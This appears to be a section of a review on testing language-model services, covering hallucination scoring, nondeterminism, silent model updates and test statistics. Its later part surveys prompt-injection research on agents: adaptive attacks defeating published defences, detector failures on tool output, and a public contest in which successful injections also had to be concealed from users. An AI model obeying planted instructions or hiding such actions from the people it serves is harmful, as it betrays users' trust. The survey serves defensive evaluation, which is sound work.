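| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but it is less certain that scoring is why hallucination persists in practice. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the 2025 analysis names two contributors, the model's lack of the fact and training that rewarded it for not abstaining, but does not separate them by experiment. Comparing o4-mini with GPT-5-mini doesn't separate them either, since the two models differ in much more than how their developers scored them.

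### Stating a threshold does not make a model follow it

Telling a language model to answer only if it is 90% sure may not make it apply that threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this kind of instruction on 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention further, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points. The models abstained more because they were given the option, not because of the stated threshold. A company that tested only whether its new instruction produced more abstentions would have wrongly concluded that the threshold worked.

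Larger models do better, up to a point. Kalai and colleagues gave stated thresholds to four leading models of early 2026, among them GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. Newer models may have improved on this, but no scoring rule can close the underlying gap. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) says that an equivalent rule provides an incentive without ensuring that the model knows its own chance of being right.

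In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive account altogether and attribute hallucination to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They argue that a transformer must always produce a continuation and has no representation of the limits of its knowledge, so better scoring can change only the style of its output. The first claim is weak because "I don't know" is also a continuation, and GPT-5-mini produced some form of it for 63% of the questions. The second conflicts with *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which found that models' internal confidence drives their decisions to abstain, even after controlling for the difficulty of each question. Models therefore have an internal signal of uncertainty, though Moon's results suggest that small models use it badly.

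Ackermann and Emanuilov's practical advice is sounder than their diagnosis. They recommend a separate program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails the check. Kalai and colleagues would have little reason to object, since their own example of a system that never hallucinates is similar.

### The price of abstaining

That example is a question-and-answer database with a calculator attached. It answers a fixed list of questions, does sums, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues conclude from it that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), however, summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. The disagreement is mostly about definitions. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with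 the true answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know" whenever a true answer exists. Nobody has shown that a system can answer every question without ever being wrong.

Suppose an assistant accurately estimates its chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly: 99% for 70 of them, 80% for 20 and 30% for the last 10. If it answers them all, it should get about 88 right and 12 wrong. With a threshold of 0.9, it answers only the first 70 and gets about one wrong, but it also withholds about 19 answers that would have been right. Kalai and colleagues measured this trade-off in real models by having each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of all questions, and its right answers from 49% to 42%. Most businesses would prefer the model that abstains, but it would rank lower on an accuracy leaderboard, which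 counts only right answers.

### Facts that only the company knows

Most of what the furniture maker needs from its assistant is not public knowledge. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) concludes from the 2024 theorem that the long tail of the training data, the many facts that hardly any text mentions, drives hallucination. The crate price in a private contract is not even in that tail, because the training data never contained it. The 20% rule also assumes that users ask about facts in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Clerks ask about their own suppliers, so if the assistant has no documents to work from, its error rate on such questions could be far higher than any figure for general knowledge.

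Training the model further on the company's own contracts is a poor remedy because most prices would each appear in only one document, and the theorem predicts many errors on such facts. Kalai and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which further training on new information first reduced hallucination and later increased it.

Retrieval is much better suited to the problem. Once the contract is in the prompt, the model doesn't need to have seen the €12 price before. The model can still misread the price clause, an error more like miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK than guessing a birthday. It can also add claims that aren't in the documents, as with the invented tax rise. Kalai and colleagues point out that their scoring argument also applies to models with search or retrieval, because right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess when the search finds no clear answer.

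*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies the penalty idea to retrieval products by testing them on questions deliberately chosen to have no answer in their documents. It deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile at 80% confidence or above. That threshold may be reasonable for an assistant that explains the holiday policy. But if a correct automatic verdict on an invoice saves €40 of a clerk's time and a wrong one costs the €3,600 overpayment, the penalty is 90 times the reward, and the threshold rises to 90/91, or about 98.9%.

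The company would still need a reliable confidence figure to compare with that threshold. Moon tried to produce one by asking each model in a fresh conversation whether its answer was correct, then adjusting the result using questions with known answers. When Moon applied an adjustment based on one set of trivia questions to another set, the method did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than giving the model the option to answer "I abstain". A confidence figure adjusted on trivia is therefore unlikely to suit supply contracts, and the furniture maker would have to adjust it on invoices whose correct verdicts it already knows.

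## Theory: what a passed test can prove

The furniture maker tests the assistant on 1,000 old invoices with known correct verdicts, and the assistant gets every one right. This would be strong evidence with conventional payment software, but it is much weaker with the assistant, because most of what makes a passed test informative holds less well for a language model.

### Requirements that nobody can finish writing

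The requirement to hold any invoice whose unit price is above the contract price carries over unchanged from conventional software, but a company doesn't need a language model to apply it. Companies want a model for the invoices that fit no simple rule, such as one for a part delivery with a credit note attached, or one with a surcharge that the contract mentions only in an annex. If someone could write down the right verdict for all of these in advance, a programmer could turn the list into code. That leaves a requirement like "hold the invoice if a careful clerk would", and two careful clerks may disagree about what that means.

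Resistance to injection is even harder to specify. A requirement such as "Ignore all instructions in invoices" is too strict, because suppliers often put legitimate instructions in them. If an invoice says "Please disregard our invoice of 3 March", a useful assistant should at least pass that on to the clerk. A tester can decide case by case which sentences the assistant should act on, but the requirement then covers only the sentences the tester thought of, and an attacker can use others.

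### Deciding whether an answer is right

With many systems, nobody can check an output without redoing the work that produced it. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, an oracle being a way to tell whether an output is correct. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) explains that this matters for generated text because testers can catch faults easily and in bulk if they have an oracle that is easy to apply, but otherwise someone has to read the text. Testers can easily check the assistant's verdict field against the clerks' decisions on old invoices, provided the clerks were right. The note has no such oracle, so a reviewer must check its claims one by one.

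Reading outputs is slow, so companies are tempted to have a language model judge them or write the expected results. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research on this practice, found that weak oracles and hallucination are the risks researchers report most often. It also points out that two checks can look identical in code even when one encodes a written specification and the other only a model's guess.

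Generated tests can also treat a program's existing mistakes as correct. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues in which models tended to write tests based on what a program did, not what its developers intended. For the invoice assistant, a model that builds tests from last month's outputs may record "matches contract" as the expected verdict for the €21 crates. The test then passes while the assistant keeps making the mistake and fails when someone corrects it. The same experiment found that the generated tests could detect more faults than those of an older automatic tool, so they have some use, but a person needs to check the expected values.

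A second model that judges the first one's answers catches fewer errors than its own error rate suggests if both models tend to fail on the same invoices. Suppose the assistant is wrong on 1% of invoices and the judge would miss an error on 10% of them. If the two fail independently, undetected errors make up 0.1% of all invoices. If they tend to fail on the same invoices, the figure can be close to 1%, almost as high as with no judge.

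Engineers met this problem long before language models, when they hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, describe the best-known test of this idea, in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too, even if the teams never spoke.

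Language models have other reasons to fail together, including shared training data and designs. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) advises treating the failures of judges from one model family as highly correlated unless measurements show otherwise. Variety helped in the paper's simulated cloud-computing tasks, where a single model approved 18.5% of unsafe changes and a panel of different models with different roles approved 0.3%. These results exclude ambiguous cases, however, and the furniture maker most needs a judge for ambiguous invoices.

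### Runs that differ

Unlike conventional software, a language model can pass a test on Monday and fail it on Tuesday when nothing has changed. The model normally draws each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, which ought to make its answers repeatable.

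In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same question even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which a large open model from the Qwen family answered the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and further differences followed.

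The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. An invoice that arrives at a busy moment may produce slightly different numbers from the same invoice at a quiet one. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

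Engineers can fix this fault. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the model slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. But a company that rents a model from a supplier cannot make this change itself, and some suppliers do not offer the temperature setting. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 lacks this setting.

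How much the variation matters depends on what the company is measuring. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it has a negligible effect on tokens whose probability is close to 0 or 1, and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. An average can therefore stay steady while individual results change. In *Validating Formal Specifications*, GPT-5's overall success rate stayed close to 96% across three runs on the same 43 requirements, but the number of valid results changed between runs for ten of them. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, are more affected because an early difference has longer to grow. According to *M-GATE* (2026), accuracy can shift by a few percentage points between repeated runs, most of all for these models.

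For the furniture maker, this mainly weakens regression tests. If the assistant misjudges a particular invoice one time in 20, a test that runs it once will pass 95% of the time, and ten runs will all pass about 60% of the time. Someone has to choose how many runs to do and how many failures to tolerate, which isn't necessary when testing the payment form.

Perfect repeatability would make debugging much easier, but it would guarantee the same answer only for exactly the same prompt. Tomorrow's invoice will have a different date and number, which makes it a different prompt, so a test passed on today's invoice would not prove that the service will handle tomorrow's correctly.

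### Inputs that resemble real use

In ordinary code, a test with 100 crates also establishes the result for 101, but this inference doesn't hold for a language model. The tester has to treat the 1,000 invoices as a sample, which supports conclusions only about the population it came from.

Littlewood and Strigini likewise held that, for software in general, a reliability figure from testing is valid only if the test cases are statistically representative of real use. They knew of no method for converting a figure from one environment to another. Old invoices represent last year's suppliers. If the company starts buying timber from a Polish sawmill that invoices in Polish and prices by volume, it can infer very little from the 1,000 correct verdicts about how well the assistant will handle the new invoices.

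The old invoices very likely also contain no injected text, so the clean result is no evidence of how the service handles injection.

### Silent updates

A company that uses an ordinary software library chooses when to install a new version and can test it first. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts this with rented language models, whose suppliers can change the model, its safety rules or the servers without changing the address that customers' programs call. It cites one incident in which a routing error affected up to 16% of requests.

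*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine suppliers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, tell their customers about such changes. All nine offered model names with a date or version number. Only five documented that customers could stay on a fixed version, and only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently referred to. The name "deepseek-chat" has been available since May 2024, but the model behind it has changed several times. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to verify that the model answering requests was the one the supplier had evaluated for safety.

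This study examined disclosure, so it cannot show how often models change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues measured that directly in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). They sent the letter "x" to 189 model addresses every hour for more than four months, asked for one token back, and recorded the probabilities that came with it. Those probabilities vary slightly because of rounding, so they used a statistical test to compare the averages over time. At one supplier, Fireworks, the method flagged nine changes on 14 addresses, a rate of 2.2 a year for each address. At another, Chutes, the rate was 0.8.

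A flagged change may be a new model or only a new type of chip, and the method cannot distinguish between them. It also works only when suppliers reveal the probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable addresses on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, did so. Still, a customer could reasonably expect something under a rented model to change about once or twice a year without announcement. Fixing the version by name is worth doing, but Chauvin and colleagues note that customers have no practical way to confirm that the supplier honours it.

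Old test results still have some value after an update, since the new version probably resembles the old one, but the company has to find out how closely. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests on which two versions choose different outcomes. If the new version changes the verdict on 12 of the 1,000 invoices, the share is 1.2%, and a clerk can read those 12. The measure misses an update that keeps the verdict but puts a false explanation in the note. It also works only if someone knows when to use it, which is why *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends running regression tests continuously instead of only before a release.

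### What 1,000 clean runs show

Even if the requirement were clear, the oracle were perfect, the invoices were a random sample of real ones, and the model stayed the same, there would still be a limit to what 1,000 correct verdicts could show.

Let p be the true failure rate. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result, which statisticians call the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. For small p, this limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this formula to surgeons reporting operations without complications, and gave it as valid for n above 30.

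With 1,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.3%. The assistant's true failure rate may be lower, even zero, but an assistant that fails on 0.3% of invoices would still have a 5% chance of passing this test. If the furniture maker processes 20,000 invoices a year, it could get 60 wrong verdicts a year from an assistant that made no errors in testing.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per million requests at that rate | Time to check the outputs, at two minutes each |
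|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 10 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 33 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 1,000 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 100,000 hours |

One full-time clerk would need about 60 years to work through the number of invoices in the last row, which is more than the company will receive in a century. If the model changes twice a year, each version will process only about 10,000 invoices before it is replaced.

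The runs must be independent, so running ten invoices 100 times each does not count as 1,000 runs. It mainly shows how the service handles those ten invoices. A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n. If a team finds one failure in 1,000 runs and then changes the developer's instructions, it cannot report the other 999 as a clean test of the new version, because they were run on the old one.

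An imperfect oracle weakens the result further. If reviewers notice only a share s of the wrong outputs, the limit becomes 3/(n × s). After 1,000 apparently clean runs, the limit is 0.375% for reviewers who catch 80% of errors and 3% for an automatic judge that catches 10%. Medical researchers have the same difficulty. When a drug is reported to have had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask first how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

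Littlewood and Strigini put the same limit more memorably. Someone who starts with no idea of a program's reliability, and then sees it run for some time without failing, should give even odds that it will run that long again without failing. After 1,000 clean invoices, there is about a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will be clean too, and about a 5% chance (1,000/21,000) that the next 20,000 will be. A company with good evidence from similar services may start with better odds, but much of its confidence then comes from that earlier evidence, which it should be able to describe.

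Both 1993 papers dealt with systems whose failure can kill people, and the requirements were far stricter than any in accounts payable. Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Testing one copy until it first failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Repairing faults along the way does not make such testing practical. In one experiment, successive repairs reduced a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and calculated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years.

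Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can run tests quickly. An invoice assistant looks like such a system. It handles a few dozen invoices a day, and a supplier's servers could run thousands of tests in that time, so computing power is not the obstacle. They warned, however, that the tester must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the argument after 20 years and reached a similar view. Much longer tests had become feasible, so the important doubts were now about whether the test equipment and the oracle, the means of judging each answer, could be trusted.

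In the same article they objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the claim, the confidence wanted in it and the money available. This matters because for many business services a modest claim is enough. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini had already noted that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk if human surgeons failed often enough. If the furniture maker's clerks wrongly approve one invoice in 200, an assistant that does so on fewer than one in 300 is an improvement. A test on 900 representative invoices with no wrong approvals is enough to support that claim, and the company can run it in a week.

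### Random inputs and chosen inputs

That conclusion holds for hallucinations and ordinary misreadings. A random sample contains the invoices that trigger them in about the same proportion as the full set. The company can therefore plan with the measured error rate until the model changes or the company starts using the assistant differently. If 0.5% of verdicts are wrong, it can expect about 100 wrong verdicts in 20,000 invoices, estimate the cost and decide whether to pay for more checking.

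An attacker chooses inputs deliberately rather than at random. The dishonest bookkeeper chooses the text of the invoice and can try another version if the first fails. An average test result on texts that somebody else chose therefore does not limit what the bookkeeper can achieve.

An attacker can greatly increase the chance of success just by making more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Butler and Finelli used the same formula for the chance that a system fails at least once during a flight. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, a vendor could accurately advertise the product as blocking 99.5% of attacks, yet the chance of at least one success is 39% over 100 attempts and 92% over 500.

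The formula applies equally to accidental errors, so an error rate of 0.5% also gives a 39% chance of at least one wrong verdict in 100 invoices. An accidental error usually costs the company one overpayment, but a successful attack gives the bookkeeper a text that can be reused on every later invoice with a higher price. For attacks, the figure that matters is therefore often the chance of a first success, which an average rate does not show.

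A clean security test is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. If testers make 1,000 attempts and all fail, the success rate for attempts of that kind may still be 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who makes another 1,000 such attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success.

All of this assumes that the attempts are independent, and in practice they rarely are. In an extreme case, an attacker has 200 possible wordings, of which one always works and the rest never do, so the average success rate is 0.5%. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times has a 0.5% chance of success, because the repeats add nothing. Picking at random again before each of the 100 attempts gives 39%, as in the formula, and trying 100 different wordings gives 50%. An attacker who already knows the working one succeeds on the first attempt. A test report that gives only the average therefore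 doesn't show how likely each of these attackers is to succeed.

Real attackers also learn. If a failed attempt reveals what triggered the refusal, the next attempt can avoid it, so the success rate rises over successive attempts. Attackers may also be able to practise on their own copy of a similar assistant, and then the furniture maker sees only the attack they settled on. Public attack competitions show better than random samples what determined people can find, but the results cover only the people who entered and the time they had.

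Defenders can lower these odds. If the company blocks a sender after ten failed attempts, that sender's overall chance of success at 0.5% per attempt falls to about 5%. If the company cuts the success rate per attempt to 0.01%, an attacker needs 5,000 attempts instead of 100 for the same 39% chance. That is nearly complete protection against a bookkeeper who sends one invoice a month, but not much against a program that sends email from a thousand addresses. Blocking also works only if the company recognises failed attempts, and a failed injection may look like an ordinary invoice that the assistant put on hold.

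### Ordinary software was never proved free of faults either

It is largely fair to object that no software meets the standard applied here to the assistant. Butler and Finelli wrote about conventional code, and the 3/n rule applies to it too. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time, so no realistic test would have found them. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical software, recommends statistical testing for the most demanding uses but recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

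Attackers could also choose the input to programs before language models existed. An attacker who knows what to type can immediately trigger a fault that would occur by chance once in 5,000 years. SQL injection was this kind of problem, and tests with normal product names would never have revealed it.

The difference appears after someone finds a fault. If the payment software wrongly approves an invoice for exactly 100 crates, a developer can find the line that compares the order with 100, see that it uses "more than" instead of "at least", and correct it. The explanation applies to every order of 100 crates, including those nobody tested. Sometimes one change removes a whole class of faults, as when developers adopted parameterised queries to prevent SQL injection.

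When the assistant wrongly approves an invoice, the developers can find the input that caused the error. They can then add a sentence to the instructions, train the model on more examples or switch to another model. Any of these may well lower the failure rate, but the developers can't work out from the change which other invoices had the same problem or whether it has been fixed for them. They have to measure again, with all the limits of measurement. The change may also make other answers worse. Littlewood and Strigini point out that repairs to ordinary code can introduce new faults too, and that in a safety-critical system there is no limit to how bad these can be. With ordinary code, however, a developer can read the changed lines and trace what depends on them, and a second developer can check the reasoning.

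Such reasoning is the one kind of evidence that does not need millions of runs. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that mathematical proof might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, although they knew of no such problem at the time. A check that blocks any payment above the contract price is a very small problem. Its logic has four cases, which a programmer can verify in a few minutes, and the result holds whatever an attacker writes in the invoice. Littlewood and Strigini also warned that a proof applies to a description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. If someone has entered €21 in the contract file by mistake, a correct check will let the €8,400 through.

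## Experiments: injection attacks on agents and their defences

Researchers usually measure an agent's resistance to injection in a simulated workplace, where they can attack it without harming anyone and count how often the attacks succeed. Several defences stopped nearly every attack in the papers that introduced them but almost none in later tests, mainly because the later tests used different attackers.

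### How AgentDojo tests an agent

Many papers on injection defences use AgentDojo, a benchmark published in 2024. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the team chat program Slack. One of the banking tasks, for example, combines paying a bill with changing the user's password. The agent calls simulated tools, which return emails, calendar entries or confirmations for it to read.

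An outsider could plausibly have written parts of this material, such as the description of a calendar event. A tester plants an instruction there that is unrelated to the user's request, for example to send an email to a particular address. When the agent has finished, ordinary code checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it completed the attacker's. For the invoice assistant, the two checks might be whether it processed the day's honest invoices correctly and whether it approved the €8,400.

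Both checks are necessary because an agent that refused to read any email would be safe but useless. The first check gives the task completion rate, and the second gives the attack success rate.

Checking an action in code is much easier than judging the wording of a note, but the check can still be wrong, and someone must still choose what counts as a successful attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found cases where AgentDojo's automatic check was wrong, and they had people rule on the disputed ones. Their main results counted an attack as successful if the agent completed the attacker's task. In a contest they also ran, the agent had to complete the user's task as well, so an attack that counted under the first rule could fail under the second.

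### Why fixed sets of attacks mislead

AgentDojo comes with a small number of prewritten attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2025, fixed attacks like these no longer worked on the leading models. A buyer who saw only those results could reasonably have thought the problem was solved.

A comparison by Nasr and colleagues shows why that would have been a mistake. They tested GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, with no added defence. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded. But a program that could try up to 800 texts in each scenario, revising them based on the model's responses, succeeded in 75% of the scenarios.

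Fixed sets also contain too few kinds of attack. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, divides injections into six classes and finds that the benchmarks behind many defence claims cover only two to four of them. It also examined a contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant protected by working defences. Participants who could observe a defence relied on different methods from those that dominate the curated collections, so the collections have the fewest examples of the attacks a determined attacker is most likely to use. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies injections along nine dimensions and finds that most of the nine benchmarks it examined cover only a small part of the resulting space.

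Training a detector on more examples of the same types of attack does little to improve it. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), a detector trained on a quarter of the examples was about as accurate (76.2%) as one trained on all of them (75.5%). In repeated runs, every attack that the detector missed belonged to a type absent from its training data. The range of attack types mattered more than the number of examples or the size of the detector. If a vendor advertises training on a million attacks but doesn't say how many types they represent, buyers therefore learn little about what the product will catch.

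### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (March 2025) reported attacks that bypassed eight defences, with success rates above 50%. That October, Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published results for 12 defences, ten aimed mainly at prompt injection and two at jailbreaking. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work and adapted it. Their success rates exceeded 90% against most of the defences.

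Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. Four are detectors, separate models that scan text for injections: PromptGuard, Model Armor, Protect AI and PIGuard. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear again. The table shows how these seven defences did on AgentDojo with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and with GPT-5 Mini. It omits the fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini, which never worked, with or without a defence.

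| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Adaptive attack succeeds (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Adaptive attack succeeds (GPT-5 Mini) | User tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
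| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

The figures for Protect AI leave out some scenarios, so they are not strictly comparable with the rest.

Other defences train the model itself to resist injection. MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive attack raised it to 96%. StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart, failed in every case tested.

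Nasr and colleagues conclude that the two prompt defences add no robustness. That is a little too strong for GPT-5 Mini, where attack success fell from 75% to 47% with Spotlighting. The drop may be partly luck, since they report that results varied a lot between runs of their search program. They also expected a larger budget to break GPT-5 Mini.

These attackers had the advantages of plentiful computing power and, when they attacked a detector, access to its confidence score. The aim was more to find out whether anyone could break each defence than to measure the effort required. Even so, in the scenarios where the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it took a median of only 13 to 46 attempts, depending on the defence. Anyone with a similar assistant to practise on could make that many in a few minutes.

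People did even better than the program. In a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, participants collectively beat all 40 challenges. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the program attempted, people collectively succeeded in all 29 and the program in 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

Nasr and colleagues did not test designs that set an agent's tool calls before it reads any outside text, because attacks on such designs are bound to fail in most of their scenarios. Their results are strong evidence against defences that try to recognise or resist hostile text, but no evidence against restricting what the agent can do.

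### Detectors on the text that agents read

A detector reads whatever a tool returns and blocks anything that looks like an injection. It is the easiest defence to buy because it requires no change to the model or the agent. Developers normally test detectors on collections of prompts and documents, but an agent mostly reads records, lists and short confirmations. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 detectors on this kind of tool output.

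Liu needed text that was certain to be harmless. AgentDojo stores the correct tool calls for every user task, so Liu ran those calls with no attacks planted and no language model involved, and collected the 339 outputs. A second benchmark, τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, supplied another 1,533. To get hostile examples, Liu planted published attacks, ran the same calls again, and labelled any output that differed from the clean version as injected.

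At their default settings, the detectors flagged between 0% and 93% of the harmless outputs. PIGuard classified the message confirming a password change as an attack with complete confidence. It flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, which would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks, because a task usually involves several outputs and one alarm is enough to stop it. A detector that rarely flags ordinary prose can still flag many tool outputs. Protect AI's second version flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of tool outputs on AgentDojo and 66.9% on τ-bench.

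Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Liu also measured how many attacks each detector caught when its threshold allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless text. The last three columns of the table use this 1% limit. BIPIA is an older benchmark made of emails, tables and code answers with planted instructions.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged (AgentDojo, default) | Harmless tasks blocked (AgentDojo, default) | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
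|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Protect AI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A company choosing a detector by its BIPIA score would have picked PIGuard, which catches almost nothing on AgentDojo at this threshold. Liu found the likely reason in PIGuard's published training data, which includes 1,116 complete BIPIA examples. The data also include 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing other attacks, so training on an attack did not help it detect that attack within unfamiliar text. Horizon-Labs, the best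 detector on both agent benchmarks, was trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu checked parts of its training data and found none of the benchmarks' attacks there.

The better detectors are worth considering, but even a 1% false alarm rate would cause many delays. If the furniture maker's assistant reads three or four separate outputs for each of 20,000 invoices a year, and the alarms are independent, the detector would hold up about 600 to 800 legitimate invoices. The detection rates are also optimistic, because Liu used fixed attacks and notes that an attacker who adapts to a particular detector would lower them.

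### The public competition

The security company Gray Swan ran a much larger contest together with AI developers and government institutes in the UK and the US. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed over three weeks for a share of $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts (about 3.2%) succeeded.

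Each scenario began partway through a conversation between a user and an agent. The participant wrote one piece of what the agent would read next, such as an email, a code comment or part of a web page, and had to get the agent to take a specific harmful action in its next turn. In one scenario, the action was to mark an email about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss it. Participants did not know which model they were attacking.

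Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that used tools for jobs such as shopping or finance were the easiest targets (4.8%), followed by those that operated a screen (3.1%) and those that wrote code (2.5%). The rates are much higher when counted by scenario instead of by attempt. In the 37 scenarios of the main rounds, participants found at least one working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

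#### Concealment

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply to the user showed no sign of the attack. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks, seven used only the action check and two used only the reply check.

Dziemian and colleagues added the second condition because users tend to read only the final reply. The agent's full log would show what happened, but it is usually too long and complex to inspect closely. In the invoice example, a clerk who reads "matches contract" has no reason to look further. The clerk would have phoned to check if the reply had said that the assistant approved the payment because of an instruction in the invoice.

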